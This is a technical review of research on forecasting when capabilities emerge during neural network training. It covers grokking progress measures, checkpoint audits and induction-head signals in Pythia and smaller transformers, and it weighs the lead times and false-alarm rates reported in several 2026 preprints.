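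Chou and colleagues found, using handwritten digits, that the representation doesn't always improve before the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking on this task by greatly enlarging the initial weights and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. During the plateau, the linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, both the decline and the grokking pattern disappeared, and Chou and colleagues consider the delayed generalization an artifact of the training settings. An alarm triggered by improving representations would probably have missed this case.

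### Existing measures on a new task

Nanda and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking* and Barak's study of sparse parity both found that networks changed internally well before their behaviour improved. In the preprint *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) tested whether the same measures would work on a different task. Their network takes two numbers from 0 to 47 and predicts whether both are odd or both are even. They calculated the measures for four runs that grokked clearly after a long plateau.

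None of the measures gave useful warning:

- Restricted loss, calculated here from the part of the output that follows the correct parity rule, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The plateau lasts thousands of epochs.
- Excluded loss, which leaves out that part of the output, kept falling on the training data and rose only near generalization.
- The distance of the weights from their starting values, based on Barak's measure, levelled off early in training.
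- The strength of the parity rule in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until about the time the test loss fell.

The first two measures failed even though the researchers knew the rule in advance. A long lead on one task therefore doesn't guarantee any lead on another. Something may still have been developing inside the network. It could have learned whether each number is odd or even before learning to compare them, and the last measure would miss this because it tracks only the comparison.

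Lin and Wang did find one earlier change by briefly raising or lowering the weight decay at many points during the plateau and measuring how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the effects followed no consistent order. Later, more weight decay reliably brought generalization forward and less delayed it. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. It shows that training had changed during the plateau, but it can't serve as a warning because detecting it required copying the network at each point and training ten altered versions until they generalized. The experiment used 239,260 training branches across three tasks.

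### Measurements taken at the moment of grokking

Researchers also use internal measures to compare networks that have generalized, for example to see whether stronger weight decay produces simpler solutions. In the July 2026 preprint *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong argues that these comparisons can mislead if they use the checkpoint at which a network groks, because the network's representation may still be changing.

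The audit mainly uses the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which measures how many directions the matrix uses substantially. The effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is direction i's share of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values. Four equally strong directions give 4, while one direction with 97% of the total and three with 1% each give about 1.2.

Truong trained multilayer perceptrons on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, long past grokking. In most settings the effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value, and in some it fell from about 50 to about 7. This compression took at least 10,000 more steps, about as long as the network had taken to grok. In a transformer, the rank at grokking was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

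The proportional error varied between settings, so it could distort comparisons between them. In one experiment, Truong fixed the total size of the weights at a different level in each setting. Two neighbouring settings had ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking, which suggests similarly complex solutions, but ranks of 42 and 12 after long training. Truong also claims in the abstract that measuring at grokking reverses the trend across settings. The appendix doesn't support this for the main experiment, because rank fell as the permitted weight size increased both at grokking and at the end of training.

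Architecture also affects how much compression remains after grokking. Adding layer normalization, which rescales a network's activations, reduced the share of compression completed by the time of grokking from 87% to 25%. This experiment used few seeds, but it suggests that comparing networks with and without normalization at grokking would partly compare different stages of development.

Published comparisons that rely on a single checkpoint at grokking therefore need a second measurement after the metric has settled, though Truong doesn't identify a published study whose conclusion this would reverse. It is also hard to tell when a metric has settled, because in some runs the rank plateaued at about 22 and much later fell again to about 4.

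### Alarms in runs that never generalize

By definition, training accuracy reaches 100% before grokking in every run that groks. It also reaches 100% in networks that memorize their data and never generalize, so it cannot predict which networks will grok. Any internal signal that accompanies memorization has the same problem. A signal that appears before grokking in every successful run is useful only if it is absent from most unsuccessful runs.

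Lin and Wang's screening of random seeds shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 runs on the parity task, 177 reached 95% test accuracy within 10,000 epochs. Suppose an alarm goes off in all 177. How often it is right depends on the other 823 runs:

| Share of the other runs with an alarm | Total alarms | Share of alarms followed by generalization |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 18% |
| 50% | about 589 | 30% |
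| 5% | about 218 | 81% |

Some of the 823 runs might have generalized with more training, but testing for false alarms requires runs like these. Lin and Wang calculated the existing measures only for runs that grokked.

Xu reports zero false positives in six control runs without weight decay, three on each task, but this means only that none of the six grokked. Xu does not say whether the alarm went off in them. It may well have, because Xu's earlier modular-arithmetic networks that did not grok still showed a 30- to 50-fold growth in curvature. If the defect grew as much in the new controls, it would meet the tenfold part of the rule. Even if the alarm stayed silent, these controls would be a limited test, since an engineer already knows whether weight decay is on. One SCAN run and one Dyck run are better tests because they failed to grok despite having weight decay, but Xu's run-by-run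 results omit them.

All of Golwala's ordinary runs grokked. In a separate experiment, cutting the learning rate tenfold after the ILDR alarm stopped two of three networks from grokking within 20,000 steps. Golwala takes this as evidence that the ILDR tracks a condition for generalization. The result also shows that a network may not generalize after the alarm if the training settings change. Golwala didn't test the same cut at other times, so the experiment doesn't show that cutting the rate after the alarm has a different effect from cutting it at another point in training.

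Not every detector has this gap. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), as Truong describes it, separates runs that grok from runs that don't and reports the tradeoff between false alarms and lead time at different thresholds. Howe's forecasting study, which includes 466 grokking runs, shows that larger samples are also possible.

### From small tasks to language models

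Language models see most of their text only once. Nanda's experiment with repeated sequences showed that a circuit can then form without replacing a memorized solution. A signal that detects the end of memorization may therefore have nothing to detect in ordinary language-model training. Finetuning for many passes over a small dataset more closely resembles the grokking experiments.

Strong weight decay also speeds up the removal of whatever the network isn't using. Xu and Golwala both set it to 1.0. At Golwala's learning rate of 0.001, a weight that receives no other updates shrinks by 0.1% per step and keeps only 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. With values more typical of language models, such as a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, the same weight keeps 97%. A 1,000-step lead on a small task therefore can't be converted into steps of language-model training.

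The ILDR also requires inputs grouped by correct answer, and Golwala says it isn't clear how the measure behaves with very many classes or unclear boundaries between them. Both conditions arise in language modeling, where there are tens of thousands of possible next tokens and many contexts have several reasonable continuations. The defect doesn't need such groups, but like an LLC for a whole network, it can't show which of the many things a model is learning caused a rise. Xu has not tested the defect on models with billions of parameters.

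Small tasks are more useful for ruling out signals than for confirming them. Researchers can train hundreds of small networks, including many that fail, and know exactly when each one generalizes. If a signal predicts generalization no better than elapsed training time here, or appears as often in failed runs as in successful ones, there is little reason to test it on a language model, which takes more compute.

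## Forecasting attention heads in language models (2022–2026)

Induction heads are easier to anticipate than most components because researchers know what they depend on. In the standard circuit, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The formation of a previous-token head might therefore be a sign that an induction head will follow, but Olsson and colleagues (2022) did not test how early or reliable this sign would be.

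In four preprints from 2026, three researchers, each working alone, tested possible signals for forecasting attention heads: the variety of a head's outputs, the structure of its weights, and the formation of the previous-token head. Their evidence about training comes from models that use at most about a billion parameters per token.

### The variety of a head's outputs

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) described a three-step method for finding the heads that perform a function. The first step doesn't require knowing what the function is. Xu ran a model on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random token pair AB and ending with another A, and collected each head's output at the second A into a matrix with one row per sequence. A head that always attends to the first token writes nearly the same vector every time, so its rows all point in nearly the same direction. A head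 that finds B writes a different vector for each B.

The participation ratio gives the effective number of directions in this matrix. It is the same formula as Truong's effective rank, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), applied to a head's outputs instead of to weights. The exponent is the entropy of the shares p_i, and each share is one squared singular value divided by the sum of them all. Two small spectra show how the ratio behaves:

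| Singular values | Shares p_i | Entropy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.89, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.19 | 3.3 |

Both matrices have four directions, but one direction dominates the first matrix.

To rank heads over a whole training run, Xu subtracted 1 from the ratio at each checkpoint, multiplied the result by the increase in the logarithm of training tokens, and added up the products. This favours heads whose outputs stay varied. Ranking heads by the largest change in the ratio fails in Pythia. The ratio for first-layer heads there starts near 60, because their untrained attention is spread over the whole text, then falls to between 2 and 30.

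In the second step, Xu screened every head for attention patterns by measuring its attention to the positions that six simple functions would need, including the previous token, the first token and the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Selectivity is this attention divided by what uniform attention would give. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity reached 50, which is about a fifth of the head's attention in a 256-token text. The threshold for the previous-token circuit was 100.

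No head could score much above 255 by this definition, yet Xu reports nearly 100 million for one previous-token head. Xu probably divided by the head's actual average attention to other positions, which can be close to zero. The two methods give nearly the same scores around the threshold of 50, but differences between very large scores mean little.

In the third step, Xu zeroed the outputs of the selected heads and compared the drop in performance with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers. Without this control, a drop might only show that those layers matter.

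### Six runs of a small model

Xu's most detailed test used a 51-million-parameter model with 128 heads, trained six times with different seeds. The training data combined simple children's stories with sequences containing a secret codeword and, later, a request for it.

In one run, four first-layer heads stood out because their participation ratios rose from about 2 at step 400 to about 22 by step 800. Removing them at step 4,000 reduced accuracy on the codeword from 84% to 15%, while accuracy was 85% after removing four other heads in the layer. Removing all 16 heads in the layer reduced accuracy to 13% but raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96. Removing only the four selected heads raised that loss to 1.82, so they were used mostly for recalling the codeword.

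Other seeds produced different heads, and the ratio did not identify all of them. In a second run, four heads in the last two layers had ratios that stood out, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. But removing the same four first-layer heads as in the first run cut it to 25%, although their ratios had not stood out in the second run. Xu gives full ablation results for only these two runs.

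The test also provides no evidence that the ratios give advance warning. In the first run, the ratios were still near their lowest at step 400, when the model had already begun to answer correctly, and they rose along with its accuracy. Xu selected the heads by how much their ratios changed between steps 200 and 1,000, the period in which the ability appeared. Someone watching a new run wouldn't know which period to use.

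In larger models, the participation ratio identified specialized heads but did not show what they specialized in. The top six heads in a 124-million-parameter model included three induction heads. Removing all six reduced accuracy on the induction prompts from 16% to under 1%, while removing random heads reduced it to 11%. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, only 3 of the 11 heads that passed the induction screen were among the top 30 by participation ratio. In the models with about a billion active parameters, heads in the first two layers and attention sinks displaced the induction heads from the top ranks. Xu acknowledges this and relies on the screen to distinguish heads by function.

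The screen did find heads that mattered in these models. Removing the three or four heads that passed it cut accuracy on the induction prompts from between 1% and 5% to 0.25% or less. With starting accuracy this low, the controls, which removed random heads, gave erratic results. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, and removing eight other random sets left it between 0.65% and 28%. Xu could not find the cause.

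Removing the previous-token heads also reduced induction to almost nothing, which fits the dependence Olsson and colleagues described. However, Xu lists the same control results for this ablation as for ablating the induction heads, although the two groups of heads are mostly in different layers. The control may therefore not have been matched to the previous-token heads.

### A twelvefold lead in Pythia 1B

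In the preprint on head turnover, Xu applied the recipe to checkpoints and reported that the participation ratio rises at or before the time a head forms. The main example is L4·H4, a head in Pythia 1B that ends training as the model's most selective induction head:

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
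| 512 | 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |

The ratio had jumped by 0.54 billion tokens into training, and Xu first saw selectivity above 50 at 6.29 billion. Xu therefore reports a roughly twelvefold lead in tokens. This is an upper bound, because Xu examined no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens in this series and the head could have crossed the threshold anywhere in between. In a separate measurement in the same preprint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, a head in Pythia 1B that Xu doesn't identify already had a selectivity of 125. If L4·H4 had also crossed by then, its lead was between twofold and fourfold, or 256 to 744 training steps.

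A lower threshold would shrink the lead further. L4·H4 had a selectivity of 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens. When Xu measured attention to random positions at later checkpoints, 99% of the scores were below about 2, so someone watching attention to the right token might have noticed this head one checkpoint after the participation ratio rose.

The signal would also have been hard to recognize at the time. At 0.54 billion tokens, L4·H4 gave the relevant token less attention than uniform attention would, so nothing yet linked it to induction, and its ratio then halved before the head formed. Xu chose this head because it had become an induction head by the end of training, and doesn't report how many of the other 127 heads showed a similar rise but never became induction heads, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

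Xu found the same order in ten induction heads across three models, with leads of one or two checkpoints. In heads that later dropped out of the induction circuit, the ratio rose and fell together with selectivity. The ratio had no lead in previous-token heads. In the 124-million-parameter model, the ratios of induction heads passed 15 between steps 800 and 1,000, while those of previous-token heads passed it anywhere between steps 800 and 4,600. The participation ratio therefore doesn't reveal the two halves of the induction circuit in the order a forecaster would want.

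### Weights that change with the function

A head's attention can change only if weights somewhere in the model change, so the weights are an obvious place to look for an earlier sign. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, looked for one in the matrix M, which combines a head's query and key weights and determines where the head attends. Ignoring positional encoding, the attention score between two positions with vectors x_i and x_j is x_iᵀ M x_j.

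Li summarized M by its eigenvalues λ. Some matrices only stretch or flip vectors along fixed perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues are real. Matrices that also turn vectors can have complex eigenvalues. The measure is

D = Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|

where Im λ is the imaginary part. A symmetric matrix has D = 0. A quarter turn in two dimensions has eigenvalues i and −i, so D = 1. Heads with random weights have a D of about 0.6.

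Pythia and many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on their position in the text. A previous-token head can use this rotation to distinguish one place back from one place forward. In three finished models of this type, the strongest previous-token heads had a higher D than most other heads, but in four models that encode position differently, they had a lower D than most. So even in finished models, whether a high or low D suggests a previous-token head depends on the architecture.

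Li then asked whether the sign appears early enough to predict a head's function, and wrote down the questions before downloading any checkpoints. To test this, Li used 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M and a related measure, the share of a head's rotation-dependent weights that distinguish forward from backward.

At step 512, the head that would become the main previous-token head already gave 37% of its attention to the previous token in both models, but it ranked in the bottom 4% of heads on the weight measure. By step 1,000, it gave 95% of its attention to the previous token and ranked in about the top tenth. Li concludes that the sign appears with the function and cannot identify the head beforehand. The difference in D between previous-token heads and other heads came later still, as D gradually fell in most of the others over the remainder of training.

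Li also tracked how strongly the induction heads' keys read from the previous-token head's output. In the small language model of Hoogland and colleagues, these connections strengthened before the attention patterns clearly changed. In Pythia, Li saw them strengthen only within the same short window. The early connection may be specific to the small model, or Pythia's checkpoints may be too far apart to show it.

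Xu's rougher comparison agrees with Li's negative result. Heads with more varied outputs tended to have output weights spread over more directions, with a correlation of 0.32, but none of the weight measures predicted induction selectivity well. These results don't rule out every signal based on weights, and Li followed only one training run of each model.

### Training around a constraint

In a second experiment, Li tested whether a network needs this weight structure. Li trained networks with two attention layers on sequences that each had their own random rule for which token follows which. The networks could therefore predict the next token well only by looking up what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Li added penalties that suppressed chosen properties of M and ran five seeds for each setting.

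Every network still learned the task and formed previous-token and induction heads, but the penalties delayed them:

- With learned position vectors, unconstrained networks formed the circuit after 600 steps. Forcing M to be symmetric increased this to 1,740 steps, or 2.9 times as long.
- With rotary positions, unconstrained networks took 940 steps. Forcing M to be symmetric made this 1.7 times as long, and suppressing the directional part of the rotation made it 1.4 times as long.

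Several of Li's recorded predictions were wrong, including that a rotary network would need the directional part. When the penalty removed that part, the previous-token head formed with different weights and still attended most strongly to the previous token.

A monitor that checks for one arrangement of weights could therefore miss a capability that forms through a different one. The attention patterns were more reliable because they appeared under every penalty. Even these patterns don't always appear, since smeared keys let an induction head form without a previous-token head.

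### Forecasting induction from its first half

Howe used the time at which the previous-token head formed to predict when copying would emerge, but didn't try to predict when the head itself would form. In his 30 small transformers with identical settings, copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The head's formation time predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned to copy, and gave a median warning of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the best rule based on loss. The slight improvement in copying before the jump was uncorrelated with the jump's timing (−0.03).

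To turn this into a forecast, Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how much the gap between the two events varied. The resulting rule predicts that copying will emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after a first-layer head's previous-token score reaches 0.10. It was right in all 15 remaining runs. Copying emerged over a 1,750-step range across runs, so a forecast based only on that range would need an interval nearly six times as wide.

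Howe then fixed the rule and tried it on settings he had not used before:

| New setting | Forecasts that held | False alarms in blocked runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 1,012 steps |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 988 steps |

Recording a rule in advance prevents an author from adjusting it to fit the results, although Howe recorded his in his own public repository and not with a third party. The samples are small, so nine successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. The second setting used the same kind of language with a new random table of which tokens tend to follow which, although Howe calls it an entirely different language.

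### A gap that scales with training time

Howe next looked for training settings that would change the fixed gap of about 975 steps. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed-gap rule had passed the blind tests because neither new setting in those tests changed the overall pace of learning much.

Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a multiple of the alarm time. If the alarm comes at step t, copying should emerge between 1.11t and 1.36t, most likely near 1.19t. He set this range before testing it with a new learning rate, and copying emerged within it in all five runs.

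The multiple works for more settings but is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval of 1,375 steps, from 6,105 to 7,480. This is nearly as wide as the full spread of the original 30 runs, so the interval is of little use for telling how one seed differs from another. A developer would still need several complete runs at the new settings to get back to a 300-step interval.

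Howe has no explanation for the fraction. He suggests that different things the network could learn compete for the same weight updates, but he has not tested this.

Results from public models support the order of events better than the 84% figure. Howe applied the same thresholds to five Pythia models and two generations of OLMo, and the previous-token head came first in all seven. The clearest case was OLMo-2, which had a previous-token score of 0.22 and no copying after 1 billion tokens. In Pythia, however, the previous-token head's lead over copying ranged from one to eight checkpoints. Copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000 in all five models, so a lead of two or more checkpoints means that the alarm came by step 256, less than halfway to emergence. The 84% figure may therefore hold only for Howe's small networks.

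Howe says that public models can't test forecasts for individual runs because each configuration has only one run. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models that do have multiple runs, with ten seeds. But if these models also have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, most seeds would appear to change at the same time.

### Blocked runs and a language designed to cause false alarms

All the runs above eventually learned to copy. To count false alarms, Howe added 15 runs to the original 30 and blocked them from learning to copy, ten by removing repetition from the training text and five by using only one layer. He expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and set off false alarms, but it never formed in those ten runs. In the language used for training, the current token alone determines the chances of the next one, so attending to the previous token is useful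 only for copying repeated text.

This made the test easy. In ordinary text, the previous token helps with many predictions unrelated to induction. Howe therefore designed a new language in which the previous token is useful in its own right, and predicted that his rule would fail there. In all ten blocked runs in that language, the previous-token head formed between steps 650 and 4,400 and caused a false alarm.

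To solve this, he used a combined rule, also set beforehand, that gives an alarm only if the previous-token score and a graded measure of copying are both above their thresholds at the same evaluation. Neither signal was reliable alone, since the copying measure had also given temporary false alarms in two of ten ordinary runs. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the new language or the ten runs without repetition from the original language. In the ten runs that learned to copy, it perfectly predicted the order in which they did so, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

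The combined rule is only partly an internal measurement, because it also requires the model's behaviour to have started changing. This would be a serious weakness if behaviour alone gave a reliable warning, but in these runs it did not. It is still uncertain how well the rule would work on other kinds of data. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, using the appropriate rule for each language. Even if all 33 were comparable, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%, and he tried only one language built to make the rule fail. Two earlier attempts at such a language had failed. The networks could not learn the first, and the second was so rich that they didn't learn induction in the time available.

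### Lessons from 466 grokking runs

Howe developed these methods on 466 existing runs in which networks trained on modular arithmetic or handwritten digits either grokked the task or failed to. Interventions in some runs changed the time of generalization by a factor of up to about 100. On ordinary digit runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalization.

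That forecaster failed when Howe applied it to runs with interventions. It relied partly on weight size to avoid false alarms, and the interventions broke the usual link between weight size and generalization. An alarm based on weight size alone gave a median warning of zero steps. A simpler probe of what the network's representations contained still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms. Howe got the best compromise by combining this probe with a range of weight sizes in which earlier experiments had shown that generalization was possible, which kept 12,400 steps of warning. Thresholds fitted to either arithmetic or digits did not work on the other.

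No forecaster could keep false alarms to 5% on modular arithmetic. Some blocked networks developed the relevant structure but still could not generalize, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before generalizing.

Another probe, which measured the spectrum of the network's representations without labels, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it gave false alarms on new blocked runs, and Howe found that it had mostly detected his interventions rather than the approach of generalization. Xu's participation ratio is a different measure, but it also summarizes a spectrum without labels, and Xu has not tested it on blocked runs.

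Howe also had to change how he dated emergence. He first used the step at which a run reached half of its own maximum, but a single late outlier could raise that maximum and move the date, so he switched to a fixed level of performance.

### Why the three results are compatible

Li's finding that a head can't be identified in advance seems to conflict with Howe's accurate forecasts, but they predict different things:

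| | Xu | Li | Howe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Variety of a head's outputs | Structure of a head's query and key weights | Attention of the previous-token head |
| Event to predict | The same head becomes an induction head | The same head becomes a previous-token head | The model starts to copy |
| Lead | One or two checkpoints | None | Median of 975 steps |
| How the author chose the head | From the end of training | From the end of training | Any first-layer head above a fixed threshold |
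| Blocked runs | None | None | 33 |

Li looked for a sign that comes before the previous-token head. Howe's alarm goes off only once that head has started to form, so its lead time comes from the delay between the previous-token head and the induction head. Li's measurements fit this, since previous-token attention rose before induction in both Pythia models. So does Xu's finding that the participation ratio gives no lead time for previous-token heads.

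It remains unclear why L4·H4's outputs became varied before the head showed any induction. The head may have begun to respond to the content of the text without yet attending to the right position, or it may have been doing something unrelated that happened to vary between sequences. Measuring the ratio for every head at every early checkpoint, with a threshold fixed in advance, would show how often such a rise leads to an induction head. Xu's three models are not enough to answer this, because each had one seed and the earliest OLMoE checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains induction heads.

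### What the forecaster must already know

Howe's method has the best evidence of the three and requires the most prior knowledge. He knew which capability to expect, which component comes before it, how to measure both, and how to build a network that could not acquire the capability. Researchers had spent several years working this out for induction heads. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor and finding one is a job for mechanistic interpretability.

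Forecasting is also harder for large models. Howe ran his experiments on one consumer graphics card, so he could complete dozens of training runs. A company usually trains its largest model once, so it has no runs with other seeds for calibrating a forecast, and no blocked runs, in which the capability can't form, for counting false alarms. Howe recommends building a library of blocked runs by removing either the training signal or the part of the architecture that the capability needs. Developers could do this with small models, but his results show that changing the learning rate, batch size or language can invalidate a rule. They would have to recheck any rule from small models at the larger scale, where blocked runs take far more compute.
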